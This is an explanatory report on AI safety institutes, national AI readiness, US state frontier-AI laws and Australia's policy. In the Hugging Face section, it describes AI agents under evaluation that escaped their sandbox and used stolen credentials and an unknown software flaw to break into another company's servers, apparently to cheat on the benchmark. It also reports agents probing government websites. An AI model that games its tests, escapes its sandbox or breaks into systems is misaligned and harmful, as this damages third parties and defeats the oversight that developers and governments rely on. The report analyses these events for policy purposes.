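# National readiness for advanced AI and the case for independent AI safety institutes

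## What is an AI safety institute, and what would make a country ready?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches the risks they pose and advises the government, usually without any power to regulate. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. By late 2026 about ten national governments had such a body or were building one.

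Interest in AI safety institutes grew out of wider criticism of how governments handle AI. Critics say that states split responsibility among many uncoordinated bodies and act only after something has gone wrong. One proposed remedy is a publicly funded institute, protected from corporate and political pressure. Whether such an institute would leave a country better prepared depends on what it can find out and what the rest of the government does with its findings.

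### Frontier models and how people test them

The institutes deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The UK government called the term contested in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and also asked its institute to examine narrow systems (ones that perform a single kind of task) where the potential for harm is high.

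Developers train these models on very large amounts of data rather than programming each ability, so even they have to find out by experiment what a finished model can do. Variengien and Martinet (2024) note in *AI Safety Institutes* that it is hard to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs or where its abilities stop. Users may extend those abilities by connecting the model to new tools.

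An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK government began with four kinds of question: whether the model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, whether it produces biased or manipulative output, whether its safeguards hold against a determined attacker, and whether it has abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that might let it escape human control. The answers describe the model rather than giving it a pass or a fail.

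*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) compares AI testing to car crash testing, and the comparison is fair. The US road safety regulator crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the measurements and sets national standards. The equivalent for AI is pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters because a released model may reach millions of users within days, and a developer cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

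The comparison with car testing has limits. Car testers have an agreed procedure, but the Associated Press found no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the news agency the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. A tester who looks only at the booking will miss the mistake. Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that a model has. A crash test shows how badly a car crumples, but an evaluator who gets a poor answer from a model does not know whether the model lacks the skill or whether a better prompt would have produced it. Partly for this reason, the UK government declined from the start to let its institute declare any system "safe".

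### How the institutes began, and what they are called now

The idea of an AI safety institute came from the UK. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT launched, the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend, and in September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) says that companies at that stage normally only briefed officials on the risks of their models.

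That changed, at least on paper, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. On the summit's second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), promised tests before and after release, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework". The US government placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Japan launched its own institute in February 2024.

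On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), agreeing to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The signatories wanted a network through which institutes could share testing resources, findings and good practice. The network formally launched that November, and a year later its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members listed in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) include Kenya, which did not sign the Seoul statement, but not the signatories Germany and Italy.

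The word "safety" has since disappeared from several institutes' names. The UK replaced it with "security" in February 2025 and changed its institute's emphasis too. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025), then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Germany is the latest country to establish an institute. Its National Security Council decided to do so on 8 June 2026, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

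| Jurisdiction | Main body in late 2026 | Origin and setting |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Safety Institute until February 2025 |
| United States | CAISSI | US AI Safety Institute from 2023, CAISI from 2025; part of NIST |
| European Union | AI Office | Regulator under the EU's AI Act, with a unit for AI safety |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | New body of 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
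| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | New role for the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | New body of November 2024 |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | New body of November 2024 within a state research institute |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | New body of January 2025 |
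| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | New body, which the government announced in November 2025 |
| Germany | German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) | "Virtual" for now, with a core from the cybersecurity office and the network regulator |

### What an institute does, and what it leaves to others

Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and identified three core functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation is not listed separately because it is part of all three. Researchers devise tests, standards writers can standardise the well-understood ones, and governments that use the same tests can compare results. In 2023, the UK government had divided the work into evaluation, research and information exchange, and Variengien and Martinet adopted that division.

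The two lists overlap a good deal and differ mainly on standards. The American institute sits inside a standards agency, while the British one left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The UK government observed that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what information AI companies can share with one another, and thought a public body could act as a trusted go-between.

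Nearly all AI safety institutes test AI models and report the results, but they can't order a company to do something and punish it for refusing, as a regulator can. The EU AI Office is an exception because it can request information from model providers and apply sanctions. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the think tank CFG, treated the office as an outlier and suggested that its risk assessment might be better off in a separate scientific body. The UK government wrote that its institute, AISI, would hold no responsibility for decisions on release. Germany has also chosen a purely non-regulatory institute. Pralle and colleagues record interest groups' argument for that choice, which was that a clear distance from regulators makes trust-based cooperation with developers possible. But developers can refuse to cooperate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second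 Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on goodwill.

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write common rules for whole industries. They work slowly because they must consult many parties and work in public. An institute can give them tested methods and the time of its specialist staff, which Araujo and colleagues expected to speed up the process.

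Unlike outsiders, a company's own safety team can study a model from the first day of training and use the developer's computers and engineers. But its employer wants to sell the product, and governments and other outsiders cannot verify the team's results. The team also cannot run tests that require secret knowledge of weapons or of a state's cyber capabilities. Even a government institute may do only part of this work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations and tells it to coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

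### Readiness as four tasks

A country is ready for advanced AI to the extent that its government can foresee serious risks, detect them as they emerge, decide how to respond, and act. An AI safety institute can do some of this itself but can only inform the rest. Suppose a forthcoming model will give amateurs real help in developing a biological weapon.

Foreseeing the danger means noticing that each generation of models does better on the relevant biology tests and estimating when the improvement will start to matter. An institute can do this measurement and research with its own staff. The UK government gave its institute a single mission, to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It proposed to track, among other things, the ability of AI systems to help build more powerful ones, since progress might then accelerate. But an institute can foresee changes in the technology better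 than their consequences. The departments that know hospital systems and labour markets should judge how those would cope.

Detection includes both finding dangerous abilities in new models and discovering that someone is already misusing a released one. The first is an institute's central skill, provided the developer grants access. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI works under voluntary agreements that give it access before deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that such tests by AISI have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Detecting misuse requires reports from companies, police forces, laboratories and the public, which testing cannot replace. The UK government said in 2023 only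 that its institute might help to set up a process for reporting harms.

The developer could then delay the release or restrict who may use the model. The government could press for either, alert its health agencies, or conclude that the benefits justify the risk. These choices involve money, rights and foreign relations as well as biology, and they belong to the company, ministers, regulators or a parliament. The institute's role is to inform these choices. Proposals for the German institute include regular assessments of the situation for the whole federal government. INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by establishing which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change the next step. Otherwise, a technically excellent evaluation may not reach anyone who can use it.

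Responding to an attack is even further removed from an institute's laboratory work. If someone attempts an attack, police, public health services and cybersecurity agencies have to act under powers and plans that already exist. The institute can lend them expertise. The UK government said its institute might provide technical support to the parts of government that must "understand and respond to AI systems". NIST has announced CAISSI guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*.

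A country could therefore have a very good institute and still be unready, because no minister has the authority to act on a warning or no agency has a plan. A government with sweeping emergency powers and no testers could act at once, but it would have to rely largely on what the companies told it.

### The argument for an institute, in outline

The case for AI safety institutes is that governments lack the technical knowledge to judge frontier models for themselves, while the developers who have it also have a conflict of interest, because they profit from releasing the models they assess. Governments can also act earlier if they learn about a model's risks before an incident. A government should therefore employ its own testers and get them access to models before release.

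In 2023, the UK government wrote that governments could develop effective policy only if they understood the technology better than they did at the time. Some developers agreed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a statement for the British launch that government capacity to measure and monitor AI models was critical to managing the risks. Three years later, the Associated Press judged that the US government's capacity to check AI systems independently had not kept pace with the systems' abilities.

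Conflicts of interest are a concern even if everyone is honest, because a company under competitive pressure chooses which tests to run, how long to spend on them and what to publish. In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them. The UK government therefore saw a role for the state in providing evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

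The point about timing connects institutes to readiness. The UK government hoped that evaluations would act as an early warning system. CFG developed this idea, arguing that while nobody knows which way the technology will go, early rules may steer it in the wrong direction and waiting may leave the public exposed. It said governments should use the uncertain period to gather information and build the capacity to change course quickly, and it saw institutes as a means to both.

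Someone could accept all of this and still not want an institute. The reasoning supports independent testing, which a private auditor or an existing agency might also provide. It also depends on tests finding the dangers that matter, and the UK government warned from the beginning that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards work. Finding a danger early also makes earlier action possible but doesn't ensure it. AISI's staff may find a flaw weeks before a launch, but they don't decide whether to release the model.

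## Why are national responses called fragmented and reactive?

Critics of national AI policy usually call it both fragmented, because nobody coordinates the bodies involved, and reactive, because it follows incidents instead of preparing for them. A country can have one fault without the other, since a single powerful ministry may still wait for a disaster before acting, and a dozen agencies may rehearse for one together.

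The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warned in an essay that AI governance could become "an accumulation of disconnected initiatives". Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that governments had responded to a series of AI incidents mostly by "debating, drafting and waiting".

A long list of agencies does not prove fragmentation. Better evidence would be a body that knew of a danger but had no way to tell the body that could act, or two governments that gave a developer conflicting instructions. A named coordinator, agencies that exchange incident reports, and joint exercises would be evidence against fragmentation. A measure that follows an incident is not necessarily reactive, since officials may already have been preparing it for months. Critics need to show that the government had no plan or draft beforehand and acted because of the incident. An earlier law weakens their case, at least if it covers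 what happened.

### An assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how prepared 24 countries were at the end of August 2026 for the risks of frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work. The writing group came from Chinese institutions. Several dozen companies, universities and other organisations in China and abroad contributed material or comments.

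The sample has 13 high-income countries (including the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Germany), eight upper-middle-income countries (including China and Brazil) and three poorer ones (India, Egypt and Ethiopia). For each country, the researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions using public documents, such as whether an official channel for reporting AI incidents exists. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and the indicators into six dimensions.

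The researchers then gave each country a tier for each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, rather than a tier based on total points. For incident reporting, tier A requires an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of the authorities handling a real incident since 2024. The researchers describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They gave no country an overall score or rank.

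| Dimension | Ratings in tier S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and implementation within government (7) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international mechanisms (14) | Cross-border risk notification and joint exercises (7) |
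| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

These results only partly support the charge of fragmentation. The most relevant indicator, coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators, is one of the stronger ones, with more than half of the countries in the top two tiers. But many countries have set up these offices without giving them a reliable supply of reports and test results. Only six countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and fewer than 40% have stable capacity for safety audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a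 system to find its weaknesses. Fourteen take part in international mechanisms, but only seven have stable arrangements for warning other countries of risks and holding joint exercises.

The scoring exaggerates some of these differences. A country can reach tier A for international participation by joining multilateral talks, sitting on the international standards committee for AI, and hosting a conference. To reach tier A for cross-border warnings, it must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and either signed a sharing agreement or issued joint guidance. Two governments that exchange warnings every week but have never joined such an exercise would get a B. The gap between 14 countries and 7 therefore reflects stricter criteria as well as weaker practice, and the other 17 countries may well share some information.

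The red-teaming figure includes tests that companies run on their own models, so it may overstate public capacity. A country with one developer that publicizes its tests may score well even if its government employs no testers.

The assessment's most serious weakness on fragmentation is that it checks whether arrangements exist, not whether they work together. It credits a country for the laws of its states or provinces, so California's AI law can improve the American result, but the federal government's attempts to override such laws do not lower it. A country can also earn tier A for coordination by having a lead body, a regulator with legal powers and some published output, even if those bodies fail to pass on a warning in time.

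The assessment also relied on public documents, and the researchers recorded a "no" when they found no evidence in the sources they searched, which penalises governments that publish little. They chose the countries partly for the availability of information, so the percentages do not represent all countries. China is among the countries assessed, and Zeng's institute resembles the bodies that earn credit in the assessment. The researchers did publish all their criteria, so others can repeat the scoring and dispute it.

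### Federal and state rules in the United States

Fragmentation is clearer in the United States. Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so several states have written their own. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed on 19 December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

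California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and send risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but requires more detail about safety measures. Large developers must also register with the state and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

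The California and New York laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They differ in when developers must report and to whom. A developer has 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident but 72 hours to tell New York, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's reports go to emergency managers, and New York's go to a new office inside its financial regulator. Illinois will add independent audits in 2027. New York has also opened a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre is a small state counterpart to the federal testing body, CAISSI.

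The federal government could have connected these efforts, but it spent much of the year trying to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some broadband funding for states with "onerous" rules. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sought comments on a statement that state AI laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation. The order and the statement were not statutes, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission had the power to displace state law.

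The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, could settle the matter. Its original text would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. On 19 November, one of its two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed turning it into a minimum standard that states could exceed. Until Congress decides, a developer preparing for New York's deadline cannot be sure how long the duty will last.

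Congress's own handling of AI is also fragmented. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI can carry out complex cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had weakened their usual refusals to help with hacking because the test was supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* gives OpenAI's account.

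The agents found a way onto the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal the answers.

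According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected it, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day. Any government could have learned of the attack and its probable origin from these announcements, but only because the two companies investigated and chose to disclose what they found. In these accounts, no public agency detected or traced the attack.

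State governments reacted first. In August, the attorneys general of 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to a model that OpenAI had "released", although the company described an internal test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by 6 September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Bonta said his office had been engaged "since the start".

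Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists claims under public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much broader than AI, and none under SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents, secure its test environments and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

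The federal response developed more slowly. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's duties include planning responses to threats that AI makes possible, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. CAISSI was poorly placed to help. The Associated Press found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

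### Which measures did the incidents cause?

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents that reached governments in 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and Australia dealt with a breach of its Medicare portal. The table below lists four cases where both the incident and some official response are on record.

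| Incident | When it happened | When a government knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged harm to ChatGPT users in Florida | Over a period, with no single date | Before June | Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive on 1 June |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July for the attack, and by 21 July for its origin | Fifteen states demanded information in August; California was investigating by 6 September and sued on 16 November |
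| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on 29 September |
| Apparently AI-aided attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions | Autumn | At once, since the attack forced the ministry offline | The prime minister warned publicly that AI could soon do significant harm |

The table is weak evidence that national responses are reactive. Every measure in the last column follows an incident, but lawsuits always follow the harm they are about, and a table that starts with incidents leaves out whatever governments had prepared earlier.

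SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the best evidence against the charge that responses are reactive. Both were signed in 2025, before any dated incident in the table. The registration portal that New York opened in November 2026 carries out a law that was almost a year old, though its date alone might make it look like a response to the summer's events. The case is less clear for the AI enforcement unit, which the state's attorney general announced the day after California sued.

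Florida's lawsuit also came almost six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so state attorneys general were already pursuing OpenAI when its agents escaped. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the complaint, which concerns dangers to the product's users, especially children. Bonta's suit is a direct response to the attack, but California already had some leverage over the company. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model.

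Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte presented a draft bill in Congress on 4 June, more than a month before the attack. According to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), it would have written existing federal programmes into law and suspended state AI rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan's later changes to the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. The summer's incidents may have prompted those changes, and so may the midterm elections of 3 November, which gave her party control of both chambers and let her consider going ahead without Obernolte.

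The charge is stronger against the White House. About eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to write response plans. Whatever his reasons for creating the force, that assignment suggests he did not think the existing plans were good enough.

A law passed early may also fail to cover the incidents that later occur. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* describes SB 53 as covering autonomous cyberattacks. But California and New York define a critical safety incident fairly narrowly, in almost the same terms. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, deception of the developer counts only outside an evaluation, and a catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in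 an evaluation, and nobody reported injuries. SB 53, which was already in force, might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the attack, and New York's RAISE Act might not have required a report either.

### Why governments tend to act late

Part of the explanation is that developers see their models' behaviour months before anyone else and decide how much of it to disclose. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company did not report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had a warning that the police lacked. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure of incidents.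 It lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British policy. A government that depends on the companies' goodwill may also hesitate to anger them.

Electoral incentives also favor reaction over prevention, because voters can see a politician respond to an attack but rarely notice one that never happened. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules to stay even if they slow AI development. But he ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the voter backlash in November, and legislators have little reason to hurry when few people vote on the issue. Opponents of regulation can also concentrate their money. After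 Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, a network of political funding groups backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president announced plans to campaign against him.

November's election result may have changed that calculation. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. If politicians believe the poll, they have more reason to act before the next incident. But the poll followed a year of alarming news, so it also fits the view that governments act only after a scare.

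Passing a law takes time even when legislators are willing. Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, the legislature passed it in June, and the governor signed it in December. It will take effect 22 months after its introduction. In Washington, most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate their own safety pact, with outside verification, because, they said, AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action".

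Fear of losing investment weakens laws as well as delaying them. California's governor vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 before signing SB 53. Jacobs reports that the Chamber of Progress, an industry lobbying group, still warned that start-ups might build elsewhere. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. After industry lobbying and negotiations with the governor, the ban was removed and the maximum fine fell to $3 million. European leaders face similar pressure. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that the president of the European Commission met senior officials in September to discuss priorities for 2027. At the meeting, her new AI adviser, the chair of Siemens, presented ways to profit from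 the technology, while others raised safety concerns.

Rivalry with China seems to delay rules that would slow American companies, because it gives opponents of regulation another argument. Senator Ted Cruz has said that separate state rules would fracture the national market and weaken the country against China. But the rivalry also seems to speed up rules that would slow Chinese companies. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support tighter controls on chip exports and requirements that developers protect their models from Chinese theft. Countries without leading developers face a different difficulty, because most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies outside their jurisdiction.

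### When dispersed or cautious government makes sense

Defenders of dispersed government say that several specialised regulators may know their fields better than one AI authority could. A medical regulator understands hospitals, and a consumer protection office understands misleading sales claims. Bonta could sue OpenAI under general laws that his staff already knew how to use. This argument holds when a harm falls mainly within one field and the responsible regulator hears about it. But when the same flaw in a model causes trouble in banks, hospitals and power companies at once, each regulator may see only a minor local fault, and nobody may notice the common source.

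Spreading AI governance across many bodies is defensible if somebody makes their work fit together. The Atlantic Council essay proposes linking the bodies in a network to keep the benefits of dispersal. It compares AI governance to the internet, which works without a central authority because independent organisations follow shared technical standards. But AI governance lacks comparable standards, and the essay itself says that organisations report AI incidents inconsistently or not at all. The British parliamentary committee also thinks no single approach is enough, but it asks the government to explain how the various laws will work together.

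Another argument for different rules is that they let governments compare results. American states have already learned from one another. New York based its law on California's but shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws share the basic elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity makes it easier to compare how the laws operate, for example which office handles reports better.

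Having separate state rules is less useful for finding out which rule makes AI safer, because the same few companies are subject to all three laws and their models are on sale in every state. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to wait the 15 days California allows. If incidents then fall, nobody can tell which state's rule caused the drop. Comparing states works better when their rules cover local users of AI, such as schools or employers, because an employer in one state may never have to follow another state's rules.

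Waiting can also be reasonable. Early accounts of an incident may be wrong, and a law based on them may address the wrong problem. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, objected to talk of "rogue" AI. She pointed to faulty reward functions and the known limits of sandboxes. Legislators who accept her explanation would probably start with rules for secure testing, while those who think the models are uncontrollable might want to stop their training. Legislators who waited six weeks, until late August, could consult detailed investigations by OpenAI, METR and others.

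Colorado shows a drawback of passing AI laws early. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a lighter one in May 2026, after the federal Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued. Companies had spent two years preparing for rules that the state then withdrew. The change can be seen as correcting a mistake or as giving way to pressure, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

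How long a government can safely wait to act depends on the harm. The World Internet Conference recommends steady monitoring for effects that build up slowly, such as those on jobs and education, because there is time to adjust. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment and setting limits in advance. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, need such tests before release.

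Waiting also assumes that the government will learn something in the meantime and can then act quickly. In July, the US government learned as much as it did largely because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish. New York needed 22 months to bring a fairly modest law from introduction to force. A legislature that works at that pace and wants to wait until a danger is clear must have a bill ready, or have given an agency emergency powers, well before it is sure it will need them.

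## How has Australia responded to advanced AI?

Australia spent two and a half years working on mandatory rules for high-risk AI, dropped them in December 2025, and in July 2026 promised new AI legislation. By then, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, but nobody in the government knew until September. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, accused the government of "delay, reactivity, and fragmentation" in an article that the trade publication IDM republished in July. A minister has since released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, so readers can check that criticism nearly day by day.

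### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

In September 2024, the Australian government published a proposal for "mandatory guardrails", which would have required companies that supply or use AI in high-impact settings to meet basic standards of fairness, accountability and transparency. Early the next year, it was still consulting on which settings counted as high-risk and how to write the rules into law, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. Fraser writes that the consultation found existing laws inadequate for the risks of AI. Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, led the work until May 2025, when Tim Ayres replaced him in a cabinet reshuffle.

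On 2 December 2025, the government published a National AI Plan without the guardrails. According to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*, the government would instead update its technology-neutral laws, which apply to conduct regardless of the tools involved, give businesses more guidance, and create an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test new AI capabilities and share its findings. In February 2026, the government scrapped a planned expert advisory body on AI after spending 15 months and A$200,000 convening it. Fraser complained that ministers had barely explained either decision.

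Others have suggested reasons for dropping the guardrails. Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* points out that leaving the law mostly alone suits the plan's main goal of attracting international investment in data centres. American pressure may have mattered too. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) reports that an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had complained about the proposed rules in a submission to President Trump. The ministers who made the decision have not confirmed either explanation.

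The government argued that existing law already covered most harms from AI, and that it could fix particular gaps as they appeared, with the institute's help. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed this approach in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. She argued that it makes sense to look for gaps in existing law first because people use AI in such varied ways. The Treasury had also concluded in October 2025 that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI.

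Critics answered that agents differ too much from the products those laws were meant for. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, likened the approach to using road rules to regulate drones, which covers some of the risks but misses most. Fraser objected that the government never acknowledged the contradiction with its earlier position.

Each side has a point about a different kind of harm. If a bank's AI system discriminates against customers, a regulator can use existing law against the bank, which operates in Australia and chose the system. It is much less clear who should be held responsible for an agent that a foreign company runs in an internal test, as in the breach of June 2026.

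### A small institute among many coordinators

The Australian AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with A$29.9 million over four years. Like most such institutes, it has no statutory powers.

On paper, the institute met a long-standing request. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a set of recommendations on Australia's cyber security bills, had called for an institute to evaluate models and tell policymakers which capabilities and risks were coming, and for a national risk assessment that included AI. The Strategist's article said that Australia had promised an institute under the Seoul Declaration of 2024, and that one would make the country less dependent on others for technical knowledge. It argued that the institute should treat AI-assisted attacks and loss of control as national security problems. Fraser thought the budget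 was far too small for the range of work the government expected, and asked for more money, greater independence and stronger powers.

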